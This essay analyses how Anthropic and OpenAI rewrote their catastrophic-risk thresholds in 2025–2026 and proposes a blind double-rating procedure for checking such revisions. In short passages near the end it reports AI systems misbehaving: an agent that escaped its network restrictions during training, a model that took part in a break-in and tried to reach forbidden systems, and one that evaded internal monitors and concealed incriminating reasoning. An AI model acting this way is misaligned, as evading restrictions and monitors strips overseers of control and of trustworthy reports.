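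The new rating was also less flattering to Anthropic, so it is hard to explain as an attempt to get a convenient label. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits the company with revealing alarming information it did not have to disclose, assuming it had not silently left out the worst. Still, the higher rating did not by itself require Anthropic to do anything burdensome. According to Axios, the company did not plan to release a stronger internal model, "Model 2", but it was not slowing development broadly. We can't tell from the rating what Anthropic would have done if "low" had required a pause.

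The rating also changed by only one step, and the policy has no written distinction between "very low" and "low". The June system card for Mythos 5 used both terms for the risk from misalignment, "low" in its summary and "very low" in the detailed assessment. The incidents are a better guide to what changed than the rating is.

Anthropic seems to have changed its estimate for automated research but kept the same label. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity specialists, notes that the rating remained "low" but that Anthropic was less sure of it, because its best task-based tests no longer distinguished between strong models. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) says the company saw early signs that AI was accelerating research. Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code added to Anthropic's main software.

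Anthropic's July revision, made only five weeks earlier, had probably not yet changed any label, although making the automated-research threshold harder to cross could look like an attempt to keep a model below it. Benzinga reports that the company did not yet believe its research was going twice as fast as it would without AI. If that is right, the result would probably have been the same under the April wording. The results could differ once AI's help doubles the pace of progress, if other causes are slowing it at the same time.

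## Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons

Six weeks before changing its automated-research threshold in July 2026, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for models that could help people create novel biological or chemical weapons. The effect of this revision is easier to isolate because Anthropic did not change the duties attached to the label. Within two weeks of the revision, the company also published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5, which was a borderline case.

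The policy has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. The lower one covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training produce known weapons. Anthropic finds it hard to say whether recent models cross this threshold, so it protects them as though they do. It uses filters that block dangerous requests, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security against theft. The May revision concerned the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons.

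### The two wordings

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a model crossed the higher threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors create or obtain, and then use, weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Under Version 3.3, which took effect on May 26, the test is whether the model can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is currently the main barrier to developing such weapons.

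| | Version 3.1 | Version 3.3 | Crossing becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Significantly helps | Substitutes for scarce experts | Harder |
| How much of the work | Not specified | All of it, from design to deployment | Harder |
| Possible harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Easier |
| Who uses it | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | For example, a program with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Unclear |
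| Point of comparison | Not specified | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Unclear |

Helping an expert is a lower standard than replacing one. Under the old wording, a model could cross the threshold by making a team of experts much faster, even if they could have done the same work without it. Under the new wording, the model has to let a team without a world-leading specialist complete the whole project as if the team had one. Anthropic suggests that there are hundreds of such specialists.

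The change in severity has the opposite effect. Unlike the old threshold, the new one covers a weapon that could cause a catastrophe on the scale of COVID-19.

The change in the example team could make the threshold easier or harder for a model to cross. A richer team needs less help from the model, but a team of recent PhDs may need more help than one backed by experts. Fixing the comparison at 2023 mainly stops the standard from drifting, because otherwise an AI laboratory could argue that each new model adds little to what the previous one offered.

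If a model crosses the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic must extend its existing protections to more kinds of use. It must also identify the most worrying routes to such weapons and give policymakers recommendations for early detection and response. Mandatory outside review and the duty to delay development depend on the automated-research threshold, not this one. Anthropic must discuss in its Risk Reports whether it has crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the safety standard it recommends to the whole industry. To meet that standard for novel weapons, a developer needs a strong argument that neither use of the model nor its theft will make a catastrophe significantly more likely.

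### Clarification or revision?

Two days after the change, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic called it "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold". It also said that its arguments that past models had not crossed the old threshold would work equally well for the new one.

Anthropic's records support a different description. Its updates page says that version 3.3 "revises" the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". The policy's changelog uses the same verb, although it describes the April changes as "mostly clarificatory". A critic could add that the revision came only two weeks before the assessment of Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic was presumably already testing and the first for which the difference between helping experts and replacing them clearly mattered. But the timing doesn't reveal a motive, since Anthropic may have noticed a flaw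 in the old wording by trying to apply it to a model near the threshold.

If the change only clarified the threshold, every model should receive the same label under both texts. The two main changes can be tested together, without the smaller ones.

| What the model can do | Version 3.1 | Version 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help experts, but only with weapons about as harmful as COVID-19 | Not crossed | Not crossed |
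| Significantly help experts with far more harmful weapons | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Replace scarce experts, but only for weapons about as harmful as COVID-19 | Not crossed | Crossed |
| Replace scarce experts for far more harmful weapons | Crossed | Crossed |

The labels differ in two of the four cases, so "revision" is the better word. Anthropic raised the bar for a model that helps experts with the most destructive weapons but can't replace them, and lowered it for a model that can replace experts only on weapons comparable to COVID-19. An AI model will usually become useful to experts before it can replace them. For the models Anthropic had in 2026, the stricter standard for how much help a model gives was therefore more likely to decide the label than the looser standard for how much harm the weapon could do.

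Anthropic's best defense is that it was already judging models by something like the new standard. In April, under the old wording, it concluded that Claude Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold because the model was limited in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgment and choosing between hypotheses. It considered the model of limited help to people who could not already develop such weapons, but was uncertain how much it might speed up people with existing expertise. These limitations are good reasons to doubt that a model can replace an expert, but weaker reasons to doubt that it can help a team that already has experts, which was the example in the old text.

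The new wording may therefore have brought the text into line with Anthropic's practice, and the company can fairly call that clarifying its intent. But outsiders had only the published text, and they could reasonably have expected from it that significant help to an expert team would meet the threshold.

Anthropic is probably right in its narrower claim that its earlier arguments still hold. Its reasons for clearing Mythos Preview concerned the model's scientific judgment, not how harmful a weapon would be, so lowering the required harm doesn't undermine them. This means that a model cleared under the old wording would also be cleared under the new one, but it doesn't settle whether a model that crossed the old threshold would also cross the new one.

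### An inherited label for Opus 4.8

Opus 4.8 was the first model Anthropic assessed under the new wording. Because the model was weaker overall than Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran only automated tests and held no exercises with human experts. It then repeated its conclusion about Mythos Preview. The first "not crossed" finding under version 3.3 therefore depended on an expert assessment Anthropic had made under version 3.1.

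Opus 4.8 beat Mythos Preview on two of the automated tests, but Anthropic discounted both results. On one, the company believed its grading script had wrongly penalized Mythos Preview for a reasonable approach. The other test asked models to predict how RNA sequences would score in an experiment. Opus 4.8 scored 0.786 and Mythos Preview 0.768, where 1 is perfect. Anthropic pointed to a new measure, limited to the top 5% of sequences, on which Opus 4.8 scored −0.029 and Mythos Preview 0.214. It reasoned that a developer would make only the most promising sequences, so errors among the rest matter less.

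That is a sensible reason, but it carries the same risk of one-sided checking as the follow-ups to the Opus 4.6 survey. In Anthropic's favor, it kept the new measure, which had made Opus 4.8 look less worrying, for the next model, Mythos 5. Mythos 5 outscored every earlier model on that measure, which made it look more worrying.

### Mythos 5 near the line

Mythos 5 needed a fresh assessment, for which Anthropic brought in biologists, chemists and other specialists. In the June 9 system card, Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It considered the model close to the threshold and thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

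The strongest evidence that the threshold had been crossed came from a crop-protection exercise. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using AI models, and each pair had 16 hours to plan a defense against a hypothetical engineered plant disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the generalists' teams outperformed all three plant disease specialists' teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days to produce without AI.

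Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had canceled out the specialists' advantage. The result fits that reading, but six teams are too few to establish it. If generalists and specialists were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five by chance. No team worked without the model, so the exercise could not measure the specialists' advantage in its absence.

Experts who probed the model for dangerous abilities called it the strongest they had evaluated. Several said it did work they would otherwise have asked a specialist consultant to do. But it rarely produced ideas they considered new, and it tended to accept a user's plan even after detecting flaws in it. In a separate trial, five teams of three people drew up harmful scenarios with the model's help, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic could not test in a laboratory whether the model's biological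 designs would work.

The company gave less weight to the impressive short exercises for two further reasons. AI models often do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, and people still need a lot of scientific and AI expertise to get the best results from them. Both reasons count strongly against the claim that a model can replace an expert, but much less against the claim that it can help a team that already has experts, who can supply the missing ideas and catch the mistakes.

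### The label under the old wording

Along with the label, Anthropic published its estimate that Mythos 5 could likely accelerate well-resourced expert teams in developing novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". It wrote in the card's summary that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is very close to version 3.1's standard of "significantly help", and that version's example was a team with expert backing. Mythos 5 therefore seems to have met the old standard for the kind of help required.

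The old label remains uncertain because of the severity clause. Anthropic's estimate covers novel weapons in general, a category that since May has included weapons comparable to COVID-19, whereas Version 3.1 counted only help with far more harmful ones. The reviewers scored how much the model helped and how feasible the plans were, and neither score measures how many people a weapon could harm. A model might speed up work on weapons at the lower end of the range without making the far more destructive ones achievable, or it might help with both, since much of the scientific knowledge could be useful for either.

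For Mythos 5, the revision could only have made the label more favorable or left it unchanged. If the model's help extended to the most destructive weapons, it would probably have crossed the old threshold, and the revision meant Anthropic did not have to say so. If the help did not extend that far, the label would have been "not crossed" under either version. The new threshold's lower standard of harm could not have caused the model to cross it, because Anthropic had already concluded that the model could not replace the necessary experts.

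Even if the new label were more favorable, the relabeling would be mechanical rather than strategic, because there is no sign that Anthropic distorted the facts, and the facts it published were unflattering. It also printed both wordings side by side in the Opus 4.8 card, so a reader can apply the old one to the new model. There is no separate judgment, by people who saw the full evidence, of how Mythos 5 would have fared under version 3.1.

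### Safeguards without the label

Anthropic also added safeguards that the label did not require. It released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with new filters that restrict advanced biological research and pass blocked requests to a weaker Opus model. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the release, notes that users can see when this happens in apps. Vetted researchers can apply for access to Mythos 5's full biological abilities. Anthropic rated the remaining risk of a catastrophe from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any earlier model and with significant uncertainty.

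These filters closely resemble the extra protections that Anthropic would have had to add if the model had crossed the threshold. Judging that it had not crossed therefore saved Anthropic little work on safeguards, so the burden of that work is less likely to have influenced the judgment.

The label still mattered somewhat. If Anthropic had said the threshold was crossed, it would have had to discuss whether its defenses met its own recommendation for the industry, which would likely require security around the fourth of five levels defined by the research organization RAND. Admitting that it fell short would have been embarrassing, but Anthropic disclosed the weakness anyway. It acknowledged that a sophisticated, well-resourced state that made a determined attempt would have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected model, for example by stealing it, though it did not believe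 such states were prioritizing an attempt.

Regulators may also be interested in the label, because the same threshold appears in Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which describes how the company meets its obligations under California and European Union rules.

### Later models

The next two models were less capable than Mythos 5, so their labels provide little information about the revised threshold. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 offered limited help to people who could not already develop such weapons. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having crossed the lower threshold but not the higher one, and did not give it the expanded biology safeguards.

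On September 1, Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that Claude Mythos 5.1 did not cross the threshold, and it kept the safeguards it had introduced with Fable 5. The model had made modest gains over Mythos 5 but had the same weaknesses in producing new ideas and judging plans. Experts also found that it sometimes misrepresented the conclusions of published research and proposed experiments that ignored practical limits. Anthropic judged that these errors kept the model below the threshold because a user needs considerable expertise to catch them.

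The company repeated the crop exercise with five biologists. The two specialist teams scored slightly higher than the three generalist teams, the reverse of the June result. But the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that generalists with the model could largely make up for their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed. This is evidence that the model can substitute for expertise, which is the standard in the new wording, but it covers only planning in one field, and the threshold requires a team to complete the whole project.

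MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, points out that the judgment depends heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human labor. Automated tests can do little to replace them, because Mythos 5.1 already matched the best people in the American job market on the RNA test, and Anthropic itself considers such tests insufficient for a decision. Yet expert ratings can vary widely. Two chemists rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it a zero.

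The experts also worked with an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 that lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic suspected that this version had somewhat more pronounced weaknesses than the released model, so the exercises may have understated the danger. The company said this modestly reduced its confidence.

In June, Anthropic estimated that Mythos 5 could likely accelerate expert teams and improve their chances of success. An outsider can use that estimate to ask whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold. Anthropic expected Mythos 5.1 to match Mythos 5 on scientific tasks and to work faster, but it did not repeat the estimate in its conclusions for Mythos 5.1 and compared the model only with the new standard of replacing scarce experts. To ask the same question about Mythos 5.1, an outsider has to assume that the June estimate still applies.

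## OpenAI's risk ratings after the cost of a "High" rating fell

In April 2025, OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework, changing both the definitions of its risk ratings and the duties attached to them. Anthropic, by contrast, kept the duties the same when it rewrote its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026. People usually summarize OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, as a ban on releasing any model rated above "medium". The 2025 version dropped that rule, and OpenAI has since released models it rates "High" and one it rates "Critical".

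### Two scores for every model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set four risk levels (low, medium, high and critical) for cybersecurity, persuasion, the ability to act autonomously, and help with biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. In each area, a model received one score before OpenAI added safeguards and another afterward, and the release rule applied only to the second. A model that first scored high could still be released if safeguards lowered its score to medium. Limiting the release to trusted customers could count as a safeguard.

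Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model that presented more than a medium risk. This is accurate for the risk score after safeguards, but the old rule did not prohibit a release solely because of the model's abilities.

OpenAI planned to obtain the second score by repeating the same tests on the model with its safeguards in place. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical comparison of the two versions, calls this method "totally inadequate". Safeguards usually work when someone asks a dangerous question directly, as in these tests, but a determined user can get around them. OpenAI could therefore have earned a "medium" rating with safeguards that would have failed against a serious attacker.

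Since April 2025, OpenAI has rated models only on what they can do, testing versions that rarely refuse requests. Safeguards don't change a "High" rating, but OpenAI may release the model once they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. One objection in the comparison is that this phrase sets no level of assurance. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it has to announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

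The requirements attached to a "High" rating therefore loosened less than the headlines suggested. Under both versions, a dangerous model needed safeguards, and OpenAI decided whether they were good enough. The rewrite dropped the requirement to bring the finished product's score back down to "medium". For models rated "High" in cybersecurity, it added a requirement for safeguards against the model's own unwanted actions before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale.

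### The old and new definitions

| | "High" in 2023 | "High" in 2025 | Crossing becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Enables people with basic training to create a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological threat, or experts to create a novel one | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Harder |
| Cybersecurity | Develops high-value attacks on hardened targets by itself, or carries out a detailed attack plan by itself | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets | Probably easier |
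| AI research | Completes novel research tasks that are a significant step toward self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Unclear |
| Persuasion | Matches a "country-wide change agent" | No longer rated | Impossible |

In the weapons category, the same model can get a lower rating under OpenAI's 2025 text than under the 2023 text, or none. A model that helps an expert create a weak novel threat was "High" in 2023 but has no label now, because the 2025 text covers novel threats only at "Critical" and only if they are highly dangerous. A model that enables anyone, even without training, to create a known threat has dropped from "Critical" to "High".

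OpenAI removed persuasion because it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would handle the risk through its usage rules and by investigating misuse. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that the removal was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. A safety researcher outside OpenAI told them it was reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release. If OpenAI reports dangers in fewer areas after this change, that would not mean its models had become less persuasive.

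OpenAI said it dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because they had played no practical part in its work. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* disagrees, arguing that they had given people a scale for comparing models. The levels also recorded smaller gains. For example, a model that doubled the speed of skilled hackers on key tasks counted as "medium" in 2023 but now gets no rating. With only two thresholds left, outsiders can no longer see a model's rating approach "High" or notice when several models stop just short of it.

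### More capable models or a cheaper label

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, even without safeguards. By June its models were approaching "High" in biology, and it described the protections it was adding. In December, Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that the company was planning as if new models could pose a "high" risk. In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model that it "treated as High" in cybersecurity. It later described a newer model, GPT‑5.6 Sol, as "assessed" at that level.

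By writing "treated as", OpenAI commits to the safeguards without asserting that the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic uses the same approach for known biological and chemical weapons. Precaution at OpenAI predates 2025, since its 2023 rules already applied once it forecast that a model would reach "high".

One explanation for the later ratings is that the models had become more dangerous. Another is that OpenAI had become more willing to use the label because it now had lighter consequences. That could happen without anyone misreporting an estimate. Suppose that OpenAI's advisers used to call a model "High" only if they thought it at least 70% likely to have crossed the threshold, and that after the rewrite they required only 30%. A model they considered 50% likely to have crossed would get the label only under the new rules, even though their estimate hadn't changed. The level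 of confidence an assessor needs is also a threshold, and OpenAI's framework doesn't give a figure for it.

Some direct evidence from cybersecurity supports the capability explanation. Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* reports that OpenAI's models succeeded in 27% of capture-the-flag exercises (practice hacking contests) in August 2025 and 76% in November. The framework did not change in between, so a less burdensome "High" rating can't explain the rise. However, OpenAI ran the tests itself, and solving practice problems is not the same as meeting the written threshold.

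The order of the ratings is less informative. If the reduced requirements for a "High" rating had been the only cause, OpenAI could have relabeled its existing models in April 2025, but it didn't treat a model as "High" in cybersecurity until ten months later. That delay fits a gradual rise in ability, but it also fits the difference in requirements, because a "High" rating requires more in cybersecurity than in biology.

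A before-and-after comparison is also unreliable because OpenAI eased the consequences of a "High" rating just as it expected to need the rating. It wrote in the 2025 framework that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could create meaningful risks of severe harm, so more "High" ratings would probably have followed even under the old rules. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be a troubling trend if companies gave risks lower priority just as their models approached them. The timing of the change fits both her concern and OpenAI's account.

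Assessors could separate the explanations through blind re-reading, applying both sets of definitions to models from before and after April 2025 and estimating the probability that each model had crossed the threshold. If the later models received higher probabilities under the same definition, they had become more capable. If models with equal probabilities were labeled "High" only after the rewrite, OpenAI had become more willing to use the label. No such probabilities are public, and Anthropic's lighter obligations make its own labels hard to interpret for the same reason. Greater ability is probably the main reason for OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings, but there is too little evidence to explain the biology ratings.

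### The evidence for rating Astra "Critical"

A "Critical" rating still carried heavy duties in 2026, so it is a better test than "High" of whether a laboratory avoids ratings that impose them. A model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal.

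OpenAI set out its evidence for GPT‑6 Astra's "Critical" rating on September 1, after saying in August that it could not rule the level out. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT‑5.6 Sol, and while taking it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with experts, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the host computer, and combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control.

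OpenAI could have argued against the label, because the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and the expert assessments it described covered one browser and one operating system. It applied the label anyway, though this was the less convenient choice. The Dallas air traffic managers did the opposite when they chose the most favorable radar sensor.

The rating also depended on the 2025 rewrite. In the 2023 text, the first condition required a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", which is far more than OpenAI showed for Astra. The second condition is the same in both versions, but OpenAI's description of Astra follows the first. Astra might therefore have been only "high" under the original wording. The rewrite made the label with the most burdensome requirements easier to reach. OpenAI said in 2025 that none of its models was at that level, so the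 change added no burden at the time.

### The cost of the label and the cost of the break-in

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the delay may be the first public example of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. But the delay also followed the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledged that its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not say how much was due to the cyber concerns and how much to the break-in. Its various accounts allow a rough estimate of each share.

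| Measure | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|
| Immediate pause in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | The break-in |
| Two-week pause in some training, including some for Astra | The break-in |
| Strictest security for all Astra work, with some of it paused until it complied | Possible "Critical" rating |
| Monitoring of every use of Astra with tools | Possible "Critical" rating |
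| Hold on the largest training run until August 28 | New safety and security standards, cause not separated |
| Advanced cyber abilities limited to selected testers at release | Astra's cyber abilities |

The two-week pause, the most publicized consequence, is therefore weak evidence about the label's effects. In August OpenAI discussed the pause in connection with both events, but in September it said that the pause followed the break-in and was meant to give it time to harden the training systems.

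In a later incident, OpenAI stopped training without a new rating. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes an agent that got around its network restrictions during training on September 20 and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and staff stopped the work about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. Astra had been "Critical" for almost three weeks by then, so the new label can't explain the halt.

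The break-in may also have influenced the rating. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT‑5.6 Sol took part in it, along with an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. Sol was rated "High", and Astra was more capable. Assessors could reasonably have concluded that test scores like Sol's indicated more danger in practice than they had thought, which would be rejudging on new evidence.

But the break-in also put OpenAI under closer scrutiny, and it would have looked reckless if it had rated Astra below "Critical" and the model had then attacked someone. A top rating for hacking ability may even have served as advertising for the model. OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but nobody can know what it would have decided if the breach had not happened.

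OpenAI released Astra broadly despite the rating. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version could do defensive work such as reviewing code for security but blocked the creation of exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. The safeguards could also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

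OpenAI itself judged these safeguards sufficient. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for harmful cyber assistance, compared with 59% for Sol. In a simulation based on the break-in, Sol tried to reach forbidden systems in 56% of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But the system card reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. Astra could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when told to try, and those monitors were one of the safeguards OpenAI was relying on.

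Astra is good evidence against the claim that laboratories will always find a way to avoid a burdensome label. OpenAI announced the possible rating before it was certain, and some of the burdens followed from that announcement alone. The case is much weaker evidence about a laboratory that has had no recent incident, or one whose policy would prevent it from releasing a "Critical" model at all.

### A standard written after the rating

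The 2025 framework did not describe the safeguards that OpenAI had to specify before it could continue developing a "Critical" model. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but Astra arrived before it had done so. The company wrote the stricter requirements in the same weeks that it was assessing the model, and it allowed work that met them to continue. It therefore had considerable control over how much a "Critical" rating would restrict its work.

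On August 18, OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework now that its models were approaching or reaching the "Critical" thresholds. On September 28, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it, and said the company was still working on a framework for this. *Safety*, OpenAI's list of safety announcements, shows no new Preparedness Framework between October 7 and November 9. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, explains the safeguards the company uses from training through release.

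OpenAI does not appear to have published the promised rewrite by then. Until it does, the written definition of "Critical" remains the one from April 2025, and the company can change that definition and the duties attached to it before it rates its next major model.

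## How to revise a threshold so that the effect can be checked

When an AI laboratory rewrites a threshold, outsiders usually see only the labels from before and after the change, so they can't tell how much of the difference comes from the new text. Health statisticians face the same problem about every ten years, when a new edition of the international list of diseases changes what counts as each cause of death. In the United States, they address it by coding the same deaths twice, once under each edition.

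### Coding the same deaths twice

American statisticians switched from the ninth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) to the tenth starting with deaths in 1999. *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001) measured the effect by recoding death certificates from 1996, which already had ninth-edition codes, under the tenth. The "comparability ratio" for each cause of death is the new count divided by the old one.

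Septicemia, a severe infection of the blood, accounted for 17,791 of these deaths under the old rules and 21,258 under the new ones, a ratio of 1.19. Viral hepatitis went from 1,346 to 1,123, a ratio of 0.83. Deaths attributed to influenza and pneumonia fell by about 30%, mainly because the new rules more often treat pneumonia as the result of another illness on the certificate. These changes are mechanical relabeling, since the certificates were the same. The CDC, the federal public health agency, advises multiplying the 1998 death rate by the ratio before comparing it with the 1999 rate. A 19% rise in recorded septicemia deaths in 1999 would not mean that the disease had become deadlier, because the new rules alone would produce that rise.

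In the statisticians' comparisons, the ratio can be 1.00 even when the new rules moved deaths between categories, because as many deaths may have entered a category as left it. A laboratory should therefore publish the old and new labels for each model, not just the two totals.

Missing cases can also distort the result. The coding software rejected about 20% of the 1996 records, and staff had coded few of those by hand when the first report came out. *A Novel Time Series Approach to Bridge Coding Changes* notes that records missing in this way are probably the hardest to code. The later public file, described in Miniño and Anderson's *Documentation for the Public Use Multiple Cause of Death File*, has both codes for all but 0.9% of 2.3 million deaths. Some of the remaining records have no new code because the statisticians had lost the original input files.

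One laboratory also cannot use another's results. According to *Cause-specific mortality time series analysis*, ratios differ between countries partly because doctors fill in death certificates differently and coders interpret the rules differently. The method is still in use, and *COVID-19 as cause of death* applies it to Dutch death certificates.

Software did most of the second coding in the American study by applying fixed rules to the same text. People who assess an AI model have to use judgment, so a second reading can change their estimate as well as the label. A laboratory therefore needs a procedure that separates changes in the estimate from changes in the label.

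### A procedure for a laboratory

1. The laboratory keeps the full evidence file for every model it assesses, including test results, expert reports and known weaknesses of the tests. It publishes a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file.
2. Assessors write down numbers before they see the threshold. For a weapons threshold, they might estimate how many months the model would save an expert team, and how much of the project a team without an expert could finish with its help. Only then do they read the threshold and give a percentage chance that the model meets it.
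3. Before a new wording takes effect, a separate group of raters scores the past files again. The files do not name the models. The raters see the old and new wordings as "A" and "B", in random order, and do not know which is in force.
4. For a fixed period, perhaps the next four models, the laboratory publishes a label under each wording. If the labels differ, the one with the heavier duties applies.
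5. Someone with no stake in the release settles disagreements, much as teachers from other schools took over the grading of New York's exams. This person receives every file on which the raters split or the laboratory disagrees with them, plus a random sample of the files on which everyone agreed.

The numbers in the second step do not depend on either wording of the threshold. If an assessor expects two models to save an expert team the same number of months but gives one a much lower chance of crossing the threshold, the assessor has to explain why. Percentages also give the finer-grained answers that METR (2026) recommended for Anthropic's staff surveys.

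A label can hide how close an estimate is to a threshold, as a case from August 2026 shows. Anthropic's public Risk Report said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the pace its threshold refers to. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. "Below two" was a fair label for 1.97, but readers would have learned more from the number.

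The random sample in the last step guards against one-sided checking, the flaw in both Anthropic's survey follow-ups and New York's regrading rules.

### An invented example

All the figures in this example are invented. A laboratory has evidence files for twelve past models, each with an estimate and a label from the time of its release. It drafts a new wording of the threshold that is stricter in one respect and looser in another, as Anthropic's revision of May 2026 was. Five raters read all twelve files and give a percentage chance that each model meets the old wording, and another for the new wording. A model counts as having crossed the threshold under a given wording if the raters' median answer is at least 50%.

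| File | At release, old wording | Second reading, old wording | Second reading, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 3 | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 20% | 25% | 15% |
| 5 | 30% | 25% | 55%, crossed |
| 6 | 35% | 40% | 30% |
| 7 | 40% | 60%, crossed | 35% |
| 8 | 45% | 65%, crossed | 60%, crossed |
| 9 | 55%, crossed | 60%, crossed | 40% |
| 10 | 60%, crossed | 70%, crossed | 45% |
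| 11 | 70%, crossed | 75%, crossed | 45% |
| 12 | 80%, crossed | 85%, crossed | 75%, crossed |
| Models crossed | 4 | 6 | 3 |

The middle column separates the effect of changed estimates from the effect of the new wording. If the laboratory published only the first and last totals, readers would see a fall from four crossings to three, and the revision would look harmless. The first and second columns use the same wording, so the two extra crossings in the second, files 7 and 8, come from changed estimates. The second and third columns use the same raters and evidence, so the difference between them comes from the wording, which removed four crossings (files 7, 9, 10 and 11) and added one (file 5), a net change of −3.

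File 7 kept the same label, although the raters judged the model more dangerous than the original assessors did. The new wording offset their higher estimate.

The split does not explain why the estimates rose. The raters may be rejudging because they know more than the original assessors did about what such test results mean in practice, or they may simply be stricter. The laboratory could also ask some of the original assessors to reread the files. If their estimates rose too, a difference between the two groups would be a less likely explanation.

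### How little twelve files can establish

The example shows exactly how these twelve labels changed, but it is a poor guide to how the new wording will affect the labels of future models. The wording changed five labels, four of them from "crossed" to "not crossed". If the wording were equally likely to change a label in either direction, a split at least that uneven would occur 37.5% of the time. The changed estimates moved two labels, both upward, and two labels would move in the same direction half the time by chance.

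The percentages contain more information than the labels. On the second reading under the old wording, eight estimates went up, two went down and two stayed the same. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the files describe successive models from one laboratory and the same five people read them all.

A finding of no change would also be weak evidence. If the new wording changed the labels of 22% of all models, a sample of twelve would still show no changes about one time in twenty.

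A single rater's answer can also decide a label. Suppose the five ratings of file 7 under the old wording were 30%, 45%, 60%, 65% and 80%. If the rater who gave 60% had given 40% instead, the median would have been 45% and the model would not have crossed the threshold.

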